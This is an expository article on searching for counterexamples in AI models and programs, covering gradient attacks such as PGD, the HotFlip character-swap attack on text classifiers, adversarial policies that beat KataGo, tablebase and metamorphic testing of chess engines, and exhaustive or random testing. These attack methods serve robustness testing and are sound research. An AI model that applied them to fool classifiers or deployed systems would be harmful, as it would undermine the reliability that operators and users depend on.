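# Searching for counterexamples in games, programs and arithmetic when gradient attacks fail

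## What counterexample search is and why gradients fail on discrete inputs

Counterexample search is the attempt to find an input for which a claim about a system is false. Mathematicians use it to test conjectures, and software testers use it to test programs. Machine learning researchers use it on models with high average scores, because these models can still have rare failures that an ordinary test set will probably miss. The standard way to find such failures in image classifiers relies on calculus. It works badly or not at all on game moves, words, digits or program text, so searchers have to use other methods.

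The wording of a claim determines what would refute it. A single wrong sum refutes the claim that a program adds any two six-digit numbers correctly, but the claim that it adds 99.999% of six-digit pairs correctly could still be true if millions of sums were wrong. The system under test is called the victim, a term from the literature on attacks, and the searcher holds it fixed during the search. A counterexample is a valid input on which the victim violates the claim. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether the victim's output is wrong. Any working calculator can serve as the oracle for addition, but even a strong human player may not be a reliable oracle for a move in Go.

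Every search also has a budget of compute, queries to the victim and human effort. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and counts the adversary's training and inference time among its measures of success. If compute didn't count, an attack could consist of training a better Go program for longer, which would expose no particular weakness in KataGo.

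### The faulty adder

For example, the victim could be a made-up faulty adder that takes two numbers of up to six digits, pads them with leading zeros and returns their sum. It is wrong only when the units column produces a carry that passes through all five other columns. It gets 999,999 + 1 wrong because the units add up to 10 and every other column holds 9 + 0, which the incoming carry raises to 10. It gets 999,989 + 1 right because the tens column holds only 8 + 0 and absorbs the carry.

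Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so the units column can start a carry in 45 ways. A later column passes on a carry without creating one of its own only if its digits add up to exactly 9, which 10 pairs do. With five later columns, that makes 45 × 10⁵, or 4.5 million, failing questions among the 10¹² ordered pairs of numbers, a rate of 4.5 in a million. The faulty adder therefore has the claimed 99.999% accuracy even though it cannot add.

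In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) to do arithmetic. They credit a model with 99.999% accuracy if it gets fewer than 10 of a million test questions wrong. The faulty adder would get an average of 4.5 wrong on a million randomly drawn questions, so it would pass this test about 98 times in 100.

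Real networks have similar flaws that are easier to find. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analyzed a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers. It handled 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but did badly on 445 + 555, where it passes through two. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it may need to account for carries from columns far to the right before it writes the leading digits. For a middle digit, it combined information from only three columns. Later work by Quirke and colleagues reports 99% accuracy for this design and gives an example error, 0901 for 555 + 446. That accuracy is consistent with how often a carry passes through two or more columns, which happens in 1.35% of random five-digit questions, 3,000 times as often as the faulty adder's flaw.

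Larger models show traces of the same problem. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) hypothesizes that language models look only one digit ahead when they add, and so miss carries that start further to the right. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all the errors on 20-digit sums came from questions with at least three carries, two of them in a row. Some arithmetic flaws don't involve long carries. An early model of Quirke and colleagues returned −000000 instead of the expected +000000 whenever the two numbers in a subtraction were identical, which happens once in a million random six-digit questions. The oracle determines whether −000000 counts as an error.

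### What the searcher can see

A searcher who has the victim network's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the network, inspect every intermediate value and compute derivatives. Security researchers call this white-box access. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines gray-box access for Go as being able to run the victim's network on any input without seeing the weights or taking gradients through the network. This still gives the attacker a lot of information, because the network returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning. Wang and colleagues point out that this situation arises whenever an attacker can run a copy of the victim. With output-only access, the most limited level, the searcher sees only the move played or the answer printed.

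These levels differ mainly in the feedback signal they provide, which is the score a search uses to rank its failed attempts by how close they came to a counterexample. Outputs alone may provide no signal, while weights provide a very rich one for images.

### How a gradient attack changes an image

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. For each image a classifier has a loss L, which is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to make L smaller. An attacker keeps the weights as they are and differentiates L with respect to the image x, which shows for every one of the 3,072 numbers whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, then takes one step:

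x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Each number in the image moves by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so thousands of imperceptible shifts add up to a large effect. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a very effective attack, repeats such steps and after each one pulls the image back inside a permitted distance from the original. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary six-layer classifier's accuracy falls from about 91% to 13% when PGD may move each number by at most 8/255.

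### Where the method breaks

A pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.53 through values that all make images, but there are no symbols between the digits 3 and 4. A network receives each symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which symbol it is, and swapping symbols moves that 1 to another place in the list. The swap covers a distance of about 1.4, compared with 0.03 for a pixel in the attack above. A derivative describes what happens close to the starting point, so it cannot reliably predict the result of such a large jump. Go has the same problem, because a point on the board either holds a stone or does not. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason why they could not apply gradient attacks directly to Go programs.

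The image attacker also knows the correct answer after each edit, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat if no pixel has changed by more than 8/255. In arithmetic, changing one digit of a number in a sum always changes the correct total, and in Go, one stone can turn a won position into a lost one. The searcher therefore has to work out the right answer again for each edited input, which takes a lot of computation in Go. Lan and colleagues got around this by adding only "meaningless" stones, which leave a player no better off than passing would. They required a stronger program, searching 800 simulated continuations, to confirm that the chances of winning had barely changed. A rule like theirs, which links the correct outputs on two related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation.

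Many edits do not produce a valid input. If a plus sign replaces a digit, the question is no longer an addition of two numbers, and a program with one random character changed often fails to compile. The rules of Go forbid a stone on an occupied point, and most rule sets also forbid a move that recreates an earlier position. People can disagree about which inputs count as valid. Wang and colleagues objected that Lan's altered boards are unrealistic because the move history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. They added that an attacker who could force the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. The objection is fair if the claim being tested is that KataGo wins its games. But the boards do refute the claim that KataGo finds an obvious move on any legal board, which is closer to what Lan and colleagues set out to test.

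Even if an attacker has the weights, the full system may have no useful derivative. KataGo's network is differentiable, but KataGo picks its moves by tree search, which repeatedly follows a sequence of possible moves, choosing a branch at each step, and evaluates the position it reaches. A very small change in the network's outputs usually alters none of these choices, but a change that crosses a threshold flips one. The search also corrects some of the network's mistakes. Lan and colleagues used a gradient-free method that was usually more than 100 times faster than brute force. It fooled the networks alone on over 90% of the positions tried, and networks with 50 simulations of search on 58%.

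Gradients are even less useful on ordinary programs. For example, the carry in addition is 1 if the digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Trained networks can behave similarly. Quirke and colleagues found that their accurate addition networks feed the carry into the answer through something very like a step function.

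The score also gives little guidance if the searcher learns only whether each of the faulty adder's answers was right. Of the 10¹² questions, 999,995,500,000 then get the same mark. The question 999,989 + 1 is one digit away from a counterexample, but it gets the same mark as 2 + 2. A counterexample needs five columns whose digits add up to 9, and a random question has an average of 0.5. Correcting the other columns one at a time doesn't change the mark until the last of them is in place. A score that measured the length of the carry chain would increase in steps, but only a searcher who already suspected carries would think of using it.

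### Gradients as a shortlist

None of this makes gradients worthless on text. An early hybrid uses them to pick promising edits and then runs the victim on the result. In Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), *HotFlip*, the victim is a classifier that reads news items character by character, and the searcher has its weights. For every position in the text and every possible replacement, the method estimates how much the loss J would change if character b replaced character a:

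estimated change = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

One forward and one backward pass through the network estimate the effect of every single-character swap. Testing each swap directly would take 13,800 runs for a 200-character text and a 70-symbol alphabet. The search keeps the ten most promising edited texts and recomputes the derivatives at each before the next edit, so each estimate covers only one edit. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 0.9 confidence. Human readers were almost as accurate on the altered texts as on the originals (85.71% against 87.49%).

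The method worked easily with misspellings because they rarely change what a sentence means. Replacing a whole word often does change the meaning, and a classifier should change its verdict if "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a word-level classifier of film reviews, they therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, among other limits. They found 41 counterexamples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. They concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models, but the result supports only the narrower claim that few turn up within one or two swaps under those rules.

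The shortlist would help less on an adder. Every swap changes the correct total, and estimating the effect of one swap at a time gives little information about a fault that appears only when six columns meet the right conditions at once.

### Failed attacks on classifiers that still fail

An attack can fail because there is nothing to find or because the attack is poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Zou and colleagues provide an example in images, where gradients are supposed to work. They trained two copies of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One copy had ordinary supervised training. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the procedure draws a label, partly at random, and rewards the network only if the label is right. A 250-step PGD attack cut the supervised copy's accuracy to 5%. The reinforcement learning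 copy scored 88.5% on unaltered images and 55.77% under the attack.

Most of that apparent robustness came from gradients that were hard for the attack to use. In the copy trained by reinforcement learning, successive steps of the attack pointed in conflicting directions and the gradients were about a sixth as long, so the attack made little progress. But when Zou and colleagues altered images to fool the supervised copy and then tested the reinforcement-learning copy on them, its accuracy dropped to 8.29%. Counterexamples therefore existed within the permitted distance for roughly 80 of every 100 test images, while the direct attack had found them for about 33.

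Their other tests gave similar results. APGD-CE, a stronger gradient attack that adapts as it runs, left the two copies at 16.71% and 15.42%, with reinforcement learning barely ahead. Square Attack, which alters random square patches and uses no gradients, left them at 11.96% and 11.6%. When PGD had a limit on each number instead of on the total distance, the gap never exceeded four points.

Oddly, the supervised copy does better under the supposedly stronger attack than under plain PGD, so comparisons between the copies within one attack are more trustworthy than comparisons across attacks. The permitted distance was also large to call imperceptible, since spreading it evenly would shift every colour value by about an eighth of its range. Neither point affects the transferred images, which came from the same PGD attack under the same limit.

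Gradient attacks often cannot run at all on discrete inputs, so their failure to find a counterexample is even weaker evidence that none exists. For example, no gradient passes through the tree search of the Go program KataGo, but Wang and colleagues used gray-box access to train an adversary that played only legal moves and won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

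## Deciding what counts as a failure

Before a search starts, the searcher has to settle which inputs are valid, what the claim is and how the oracle will judge an output. An oracle raises a false alarm when it marks a correct output as wrong, and it misses a failure when it passes a wrong one. If failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real failures. If an oracle wrongly rejected one correct sum in 10,000, a million random questions to the faulty adder would produce about 100 false alarms and an average of 4.5 real failures. Steering the search towards flagged inputs makes this worse, because the search will find inputs that fool the oracle as readily as inputs on which the victim fails.

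The chess engine Stockfish scores positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with positive scores favouring White. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave it an illegal position with a white pawn on the first rank, and it returned +511. That score cannot be wrong, because the position has no correct score. Other illegal positions, such as those with both kings in check, are harder to spot, and Stockfish sometimes crashes on them. Whether a crash is a failure depends on whether the claim being tested covers illegal input.

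The claim being tested also needs to be precise. "Stockfish gives a position and its mirror image the same score" doesn't specify how far ahead Stockfish may look, how close the scores must be or which positions count, and whether the claim is true depends on all three.

### Answers that a computer can work out

Arithmetic has the most reliable oracle, because a program can compute the correct total and compare it with the answer given. Most false alarms come from disagreements about format, such as whether −000000 is an acceptable zero. Misses come from badly written oracles. For example, ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, and near 10²⁰ neighbouring values are 16,384 apart. A floating-point check of 20-digit sums could therefore pass an answer that is wrong by several thousand. Exact integer arithmetic avoids this.

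Chess has no formula for the correct result, but computers have solved every position with only a few pieces. The minimax value of a position is its result if both sides play perfectly: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A tablebase lists this value for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes how programs build a tablebase by working backwards from finished positions.

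The program starts with checkmates, which are lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Each round uses the marks from earlier rounds, so the program first finds wins in one move, then positions where the player to move cannot avoid one, then wins in two moves. When a round adds no new marks, the unmarked positions are draws, because neither side can force a win. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those positions first.

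The tables grow quickly as pieces are added. Anderson and colleagues used a six-piece table and said the proprietary seven-piece tables of the time took up over a hundred terabytes. A free seven-piece set, Syzygy, followed. According to Lichess's *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo began generating it on two machines, one of which had 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

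When a tablebase is the oracle, a move is an error if it worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a forced win into a draw. Anderson and colleagues applied this rule to human games. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used tablebases to test the engine Leela Chess Zero in endgames with three and four pieces, and *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) used them to test both Stockfish and Leela. Some Go endgames also have exact solutions, which *Analysing KataGo* (2024) used to test KataGo.

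False alarms are rare here, but they can arise from the chess rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A table that ignores this rule can list a position as won even though the opponent could claim a draw first, and the oracle would wrongly count a move that gives up the win as a mistake. Anderson and colleagues judged the effect negligible in their data. The Syzygy tables account for the rule by storing the distance to the next capture, pawn move or mate.

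The definition of an error also misses some poor moves. No move in a lost position counts as an error, because the value cannot get any worse, so even a move that allows immediate checkmate passes. Two drawing moves count as equally good even if one is much harder for the opponent to answer. The main limitation is that the tables don't cover positions with as many as 20 pieces.

### Another program as the reference

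Where no exact answer is available, the searcher can give the same input to two programs and look for disagreements, which software testers call differential testing. Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Testing* describes a form of it that chess programmers use on move generators, the part of an engine that lists legal moves. The test, called perft, counts all sequences of legal moves of a given length and compares the total with a trusted program's. Counting each player's turn as one move, there are 20 sequences of one move from the starting position, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. A generator that lacks the en passant capture would match every total up to four moves, because the earliest such capture comes on the fifth. At five moves its total would be 258 short of the correct 4,865,609.

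A disagreement shows that at least one of the programs is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the programs may share a fault. For example, comparing the faulty adder with a second adder built to the same design would not reveal the fault.

A stronger engine is a less reliable reference because its scores are estimates. Anderson and colleagues rejected engines as a source of error labels for this reason. An engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result, and there is no clear rule for when a difference in scores counts as a mistake.

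Hu and colleagues asked six language models to score chess positions, and one position shows how such a reference can mislead. Black is in check and has one legal reply. Stockfish scored the position at −637 at depth 12, meaning it looked 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat both returned −30,000, a score that stands for a forced checkmate. At depth 18, Stockfish found a forced mate in eight, which supports both answers even though they are far from −637. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 0, which is wrong at either depth.

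A win over the victim in a whole game needs a further check, because the winner may simply be the stronger player. Wang and colleagues could call their adversary's wins over KataGo an exploit partly because human amateurs beat the adversary.

### Rules that link two answers

A metamorphic relation does not require the correct answer to any single question. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write such a rule as two conditions, P on the inputs and Q on the answers. If the inputs satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q, so the victim f should satisfy

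P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If Q fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though the check does not show which one. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception. Every violation of these rules is a real error, but restricting the search to them means finding fewer errors.

The faulty adder shows how such relations can miss wrong answers. Suppose it drops the final carry, so it answers 000,000 to 999,999 + 1. One relation is that a + b and b + a must have the same total. The faulty adder always satisfies it, because its wrong answers are the same in either order. Another is that raising b by 1 must raise the total by 1. This catches the fault between 999,999 + 0 and 999,999 + 1, but not between 999,999 + 1 and 999,999 + 2, where both totals are a million too small.

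In a similar case from chess, Hu and colleagues took a position that Stockfish scored at −447 and swapped the colours of the two sides, which should reverse the sign of the score. DeepSeek Chat scored the two positions at −150 and +150, so it passed the test perfectly even though both scores were far from Stockfish's.

False alarms arise when the relation is not quite true. Flipping a chessboard from left to right puts the kings on the wrong file for castling, so the two positions are equivalent only if neither side can still castle. In Hu and colleagues' left–right test, the flip removed castling rights in 349 of the 500 pairs. The team kept a pair only if Stockfish scored its two positions within 80 centipawns of each other, which limits the error but makes the rule approximate.

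### Stockfish and its mirror image

Méndez and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, applied relations of this kind to Stockfish 15 and other engines. One swaps the colours and turns the board round, so that Black gets exactly the position White had. Another flips the board from left to right or, if there are no pawns, along a diagonal. A third replaces a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, and requires that the score not get worse for its owner. This does not always hold, because the new queen can stalemate the opponent, which makes the game a draw. The last relation requires the score to stay roughly the same after the engine's own recommended move.

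To tolerate small differences, the test counts two scores x and y as violating a relation only if they differ by more than ε centipawns and the ratio |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) also exceeds δ. With ε = 25 and δ = 0.25, scores of 1,000 and 1,100 pass because the ratio is 0.05, and either score means a won game. Scores of 50 and 150 fail with a ratio of 0.5, because the first is a slight edge and the second a comfortable one.

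Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reran the original code and got almost the same percentages. The colour swap produced violations in 30.93% of positions at tight thresholds (ε = 10, δ = 0.05) and 10.48% at loose ones (ε = 100, δ = 0.5). At face value, the result at loose thresholds means that one of the world's strongest chess programs was badly inconsistent on about a tenth of the positions.

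Martin and colleagues doubted that this mattered in practice. Stockfish had searched only to depth 10, or five moves by each player, and the dataset mixed real games with random positions, endgames and checkmate puzzles. They changed one factor at a time. Deeper search alone did not help. On the original positions, depths of 15 and 20 raised the colour-swap violations by 6.9 percentage points, averaged over the thresholds, and lowered the left–right violations by only 1.9. At depth 10, keeping only the 600 or so positions from real games left the average unchanged, but large discrepancies fell from about 10% of positions to about 1%.

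On the positions from real games, increasing the search depth from 10 to 20 cut colour-swap violations by an average of 7.7 points. Martin and colleagues also collected 21,000 positions from games on the chess site Lichess. At depth 20, an average of 3.4% violated the left–right relation, and almost none did when the test's tolerance was above 30 centipawns.

In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, the violations appear and disappear as the search depth changes. At depth 20, Stockfish scored the position at +66 and its colour-swapped twin at −217, where −66 would have been consistent. The sizes differ by 151 centipawns, or 0.53 of their sum, so the pair fails even the loose thresholds. With ε = 25 and δ = 0.25, the relation fails at depth 10, holds at every depth from 12 to 19, fails at 20, 22 and 24, and holds from 25 to 30, where the plot ends. Testing only at depth 19 would therefore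 have found no failure.

Martin and colleagues also claim that every position has a depth beyond which the violations stop. They checked this on 200 realistic positions, with no depth limit and a timeout of 15 minutes. This doesn't prove the claim, because a longer run might produce another violation, but it does suggest that violations are uncommon at the depths serious players use.

Martin and colleagues then looked for the cause in Stockfish's code. The engine skips lines of play that cannot beat what it has already found, a method called alpha–beta pruning, so the order in which it examines moves affects which lines it skips. Turning the board changes the order in which the engine lists legal moves. To test this explanation, they altered the program to list a position's moves and its twin's moves in matching order. At depth 10, this removed the difference in 95.4% of the random positions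 that had shown one, and in 64.45% of those from Lichess. At depth 20, the figures were only 10.0% and 4.94%, although about half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4 pawns.

They concluded that the behaviour is "a feature, not a bug", since a fixed order would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That is a good answer to the claim that Stockfish has serious faults as a player, but the violations still refute the claim that its scores are independent of the board's orientation, whatever their cause. Some of the violations are also large. In more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess positions, Stockfish found a forced mate in one version of a position and not in the other. Matching the move order fixed roughly half of these cases, and those that remained unexplained seemed to be mostly positions one side was already winning easily.

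A counterexample is therefore specific to one victim at particular settings, and even the build of the program can matter. Méndez and colleagues counted four violations of the colour-swap relation in one game from the 2021 world championship match. In the same game, Martin and colleagues found one violation with a different build of the same version and none with Stockfish 16.

### Judgement by people and models

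When no automatic check can settle whether an output is a failure, people have to judge it, and their standards vary with the case. Martin and colleagues asked four titled chess players how large a change in score they would consider significant. One said that 0.3 pawns can matter in a quiet position, and another said that a loss of five pawns can be acceptable in a chaotic one. Any fixed threshold will therefore raise false alarms in chaotic positions and miss errors in quiet ones. People also make mistakes. The readers in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment misjudged about one in eight unaltered news items.

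Language models can judge far more cases than people can, but they can make errors just as basic. When Hu and colleagues told six models to reject illegal chess positions, the models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them. The models also refused to score some legal positions that the team had rotated, and in most of these refusals they wrongly called the position illegal. A search that used such a model to filter inputs would accept some invalid ones and discard some valid ones.

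### Confirming a candidate

An input the oracle flags is only a candidate failure. Four checks remove most false alarms and take little compute compared with the search.

1. Is the input legal? A program other than the one that generated the input should check it. For a metamorphic relation, the check must cover both inputs and anything the transformation may have changed, such as castling rights.

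2. Does the failure happen again? Stockfish on a single thread is deterministic, and Martin and colleagues got identical results when they repeated their runs. If the victim's output is partly random, the searcher should run it many times and report how often it fails. Either way, the report should include the victim's version, build and settings.

3. Does it survive a stronger setting? The searcher should try a range of search depths, since a single deeper run can agree by luck. A failure that disappears still refutes a claim about the original setting, but it says little about the victim at full strength. Extra search does not always remove failures: Fluri and colleagues found that they became rarer in Leela Chess Zero but did not vanish with eight times as much search.

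4. What is the smallest input that still fails? Software testers call this test-case reduction. The searcher simplifies the input step by step, runs the victim after each step and keeps the change only if the failure remains. In chess, this could mean removing one piece at a time while the position stays legal.

Reduction can get stuck if the steps are too small. Suppose a random search of the faulty adder finds 483,729 + 516,275, which should give 1,000,004. A reducer that lowers one digit at a time can turn the 9 at the end of the first number into a 5, but it then stops at 483,725 + 516,275, which still looks like an arbitrary sum. Lowering a digit in any other column would bring that column's sum below 9, which stops the carry and makes the failure disappear. A reducer that can also move part of a digit from one number to the other, leaving the column's total unchanged, reaches 999,999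 + 1, where the long carry is obvious.

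## Testing every input, every class of inputs, or a random sample

The most direct search runs the victim on every valid input and gives each answer to the oracle. If the oracle is reliable, the search settles the claim and finds every failure. It needs no feedback signal, only access to the victim's outputs. How long it takes depends on the number of inputs and how fast the victim answers.

Ordinary functions run much faster than game engines. Oil Shell's *float_test.cc*, a test file from an open-source command-line shell, contains a loop that can compare a function with a reference on all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) 32-bit floating-point numbers. According to a comment in the file, a run on a single thread took 12 minutes, or about six million tests a second. In *Analysing KataGo*, the engine took 64.1 seconds to analyse 126 Go endgames with 100 visits each, or about two endgames a second.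 (A visit is one position that the tree search evaluates before the engine chooses a move.) The table shows how long a full test would take at a million tests a second and at two tests a second.

| Inputs | Number | At a million a second | At two a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers, addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 0.01 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Positions in nine chess endgames with three or four pieces | 20.7 million | 21 seconds | 120 days |
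| Winning and drawn positions in six chess endgames with five pieces | about 830 million | 14 minutes | 13 years |
| 32-bit floating-point numbers | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 68 years |
| Pairs of six-digit numbers | 10¹² | 12 days | 16,000 years |
| Pairs of ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years | 1.6 trillion years |
| Arrangements of stones on a Go board | 1.7 × 10¹⁷² | over 10¹⁵⁸ years | over 10¹⁶⁴ years |

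Addition modulo 113 adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The chess counts come from the two tablebase studies of Leela Chess Zero. The second study sampled 1% of its five-piece positions, so its count is an estimate. The Go figure, 3³⁶¹, counts every way to make each of the 361 points empty, black or white, including many illegal arrangements.

Testing every board position can still miss some inputs. Leela's network takes the preceding positions as input along with the current one, so the same board with a different history is a different input. Sadmine and colleagues removed other variations in the input by switching off castling and en passant and fixing the move counters. If the victim's output is partly random, running it once on every input gives only one sample of its behaviour per input.

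### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Haque and colleagues tested Leela on every position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, except lost positions and those where no legal move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if, according to the tablebases, it worsened the result. They ran Leela on a single thread to make the results repeatable and turned off a shortcut that drops unpromising moves early.

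They compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one came from just after the start of training and had a rating of 1717, and the strong one had a rating of 3062. Each chose moves first without any search and then with 400 simulations of tree search. Adding up the nine endgames gives these totals:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
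| Strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network with search made no mistakes in four of the nine endgames, including all 2.4 million positions with a king and rook on each side. For that version of Leela at that setting, the claim of perfect play on the tested positions in those four endgames is true. All 714 mistakes were in the other five endgames, 423 of them in positions with a king and pawn on each side.

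A random test could easily have missed some of these. With a king and pawn against a king and queen, Leela made 13 mistakes in 4.3 million positions. A tester drawing positions at random without repeats would have to check about 890,000 of them, a fifth of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

Haque and colleagues also looked for patterns in the complete list. In the endgame with a queen against a rook, the engine with search went wrong only where the win, or the loss that would punish a bad move, was many moves away. More search sometimes made the engine's choice worse before improving it. In one position the network alone chose the winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a king move that only draws. Leela returned to the pawn move permanently at about 2,700 simulations. In another position it needed about 12,000 simulations to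 find a winning move.

Sadmine and colleagues had too many five-piece positions to test them all, so they sampled 1% and kept the 8.3 million that were winning or drawn. Without search, Leela's network gave up the win in 3.4% of winning positions with a bishop and knight against a pawn, and Stockfish's network did so in 4.3%. A 1% sample is large enough to find errors that common, but if an endgame had only 13 positions where a network failed, the sample would include at least one of them only about 12% of the time.

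### Using symmetry

Some ways of reducing the number of inputs take little work. Since a + b and b + a have the same total, a tester can run only one of them, which cuts six-digit addition from a trillion questions to about 500 billion. Rotating and reflecting the board gives up to eight equivalent versions of a chess position without pawns, and Haque and colleagues counted these as one position.

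Equivalent chess positions have the same result, but an engine may evaluate them differently. As the previous section described, Stockfish can give a position and its mirror image different scores. Leela's 714 mistakes therefore cover only one version of each position, and its play on the others is unknown. Haque and colleagues list testing those as future work. In a test of this kind, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 pawnless positions, applied the seven other board symmetries to each and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluations.

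The number of possible games shrinks without any such assumption if the victim is deterministic and ignores the history of the game. Such a victim always answers a position with the same move, so only the opponent's choices can change how the game goes. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns for at most 42 turns, so there are at most 7⁴², or about 3 × 10³⁵, sequences of moves. Against a fixed victim, there are at most 7²¹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁷. This is still far too many to play out, which is one reason to train an adversary to choose the opponent's moves.

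### Testing everything up to a size

Bounded-exhaustive testing covers every input up to a chosen size. *CDDiff* (2014) describes a tool that searches for an example that one software design allows and another forbids. The tool finds such an example if one exists with at most k objects, but it cannot detect larger ones.

The usual justification for testing every input up to a small size is the small-scope hypothesis, a rule of thumb that most faults have at least one small counterexample. The evidence for it depends on the programs tested. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) describes a tool that generates test cases to tell apart 16 candidate specifications for each of 28 problems. Raising the size limit from 3 to 7 made the tool much slower without reducing the average number of test cases, so a limit of 3 was close to ideal. This only modestly supports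 the hypothesis, because the experiment measured how many tests the tool needed, not how many faults small tests would miss.

Small limits are attractive because running time rises steeply with the limit. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) gives running times for small programs at five size limits. A test of a program for the queens puzzle (placing queens on a board so that none attacks another) took 0.04 seconds at the second-smallest limit and 5 seconds at the middle one. At the next limit, even a 1% sample took 35 seconds, and a 10% sample timed out.

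For the faulty adder, whether testing all small inputs finds the fault depends on how the tester defines small. Testing all pairs of numbers of up to five digits takes 10¹⁰ questions, or nearly three hours at a million a second. The adder will answer them all correctly, because the fault occurs only when the leading column adds up to 9, and these questions leave that column empty. Pairing every possible first number with every single-digit second number takes only 10⁷ questions, and the adder gets 45 of them wrong, including 999,999 + 1. Using only the digits 0, 1 and 9 in both numbers takes even fewer questions, 3¹² = 531,441, and the adder gets 96 of them wrong.

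### One test per class

A tester can also sort inputs into classes and run one from each. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) states the assumption behind this formally and calls it the uniformity hypothesis. For a class C and a test τ in C,

victim passes τ ⇒ victim passes every test in C

Bounded testing assumes that if a victim passes every test up to a certain size, it passes them all. The same work calls this assumption the regularity hypothesis.

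For addition, a natural way to sort columns is by whether their two digits add up to less than 9, exactly 9 or more than 9, since this determines whether a column never carries, carries only when it receives a carry, or always carries. The three groups hold 45, 10 and 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. Six columns with three possibilities each make 3⁶ = 729 classes.

The faulty adder's 4.5 million failing questions make up exactly one of these classes, so testing one question from each of the 729 classes is certain to find the fault. Random sampling rarely reaches the failing class because it is so small compared with the largest, which has 8.3 billion questions.

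The method fails if the classes are too coarse. Suppose the tester classifies questions only by which of the six columns pass on a carry, which makes 64 classes. The failing questions are then in the same class as every other question in which all six columns carry, such as 777,777 + 777,777. That class has 45 × 55⁵ questions, or about 22.6 billion, and only one in 5,033 fails. One random test per class would miss the fault 99.98% of the time.

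Testing one question from each class can also fail when the fault is unrelated to the classes. Suppose an adder is wrong only when the two numbers are identical, much like the early network of Quirke and colleagues that returned −000000. Doubled numbers appear in 64 of the 729 classes, and in each of those they make up one question in 531,441. Testing one random question from each class has about a 0.012% chance of finding the fault. Testing 729 questions drawn at random from all 10¹² has a 0.073% chance, six times as high. Sorting by carries does worse here because most of the tests fall in small classes that contain no doubled numbers.

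Real networks can behave uniformly within a class, at least for carries. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports experiments on transformers that add three- and four-digit numbers. When the researchers disabled the last layer of one four-digit network, it got the affected digit wrong in every question that needed a carry there, and adding 1 to that digit by hand corrected every error. This is good evidence that the network handled carries the same way throughout the class, but not that a different, rarer fault would also affect the whole class.

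### Random samples

A random test requires no theory of how the victim fails. If a fraction p of all inputs fails, then the chance that n independent random tests miss every failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The faulty adder fails on a random question with probability p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. A test of 100,000 questions misses the fault with probability e^(−0.45), or about 64%, and a test of a million with probability e^(−4.5), or about 1%. A 95% chance of at least one failure requires about 666,000 questions.

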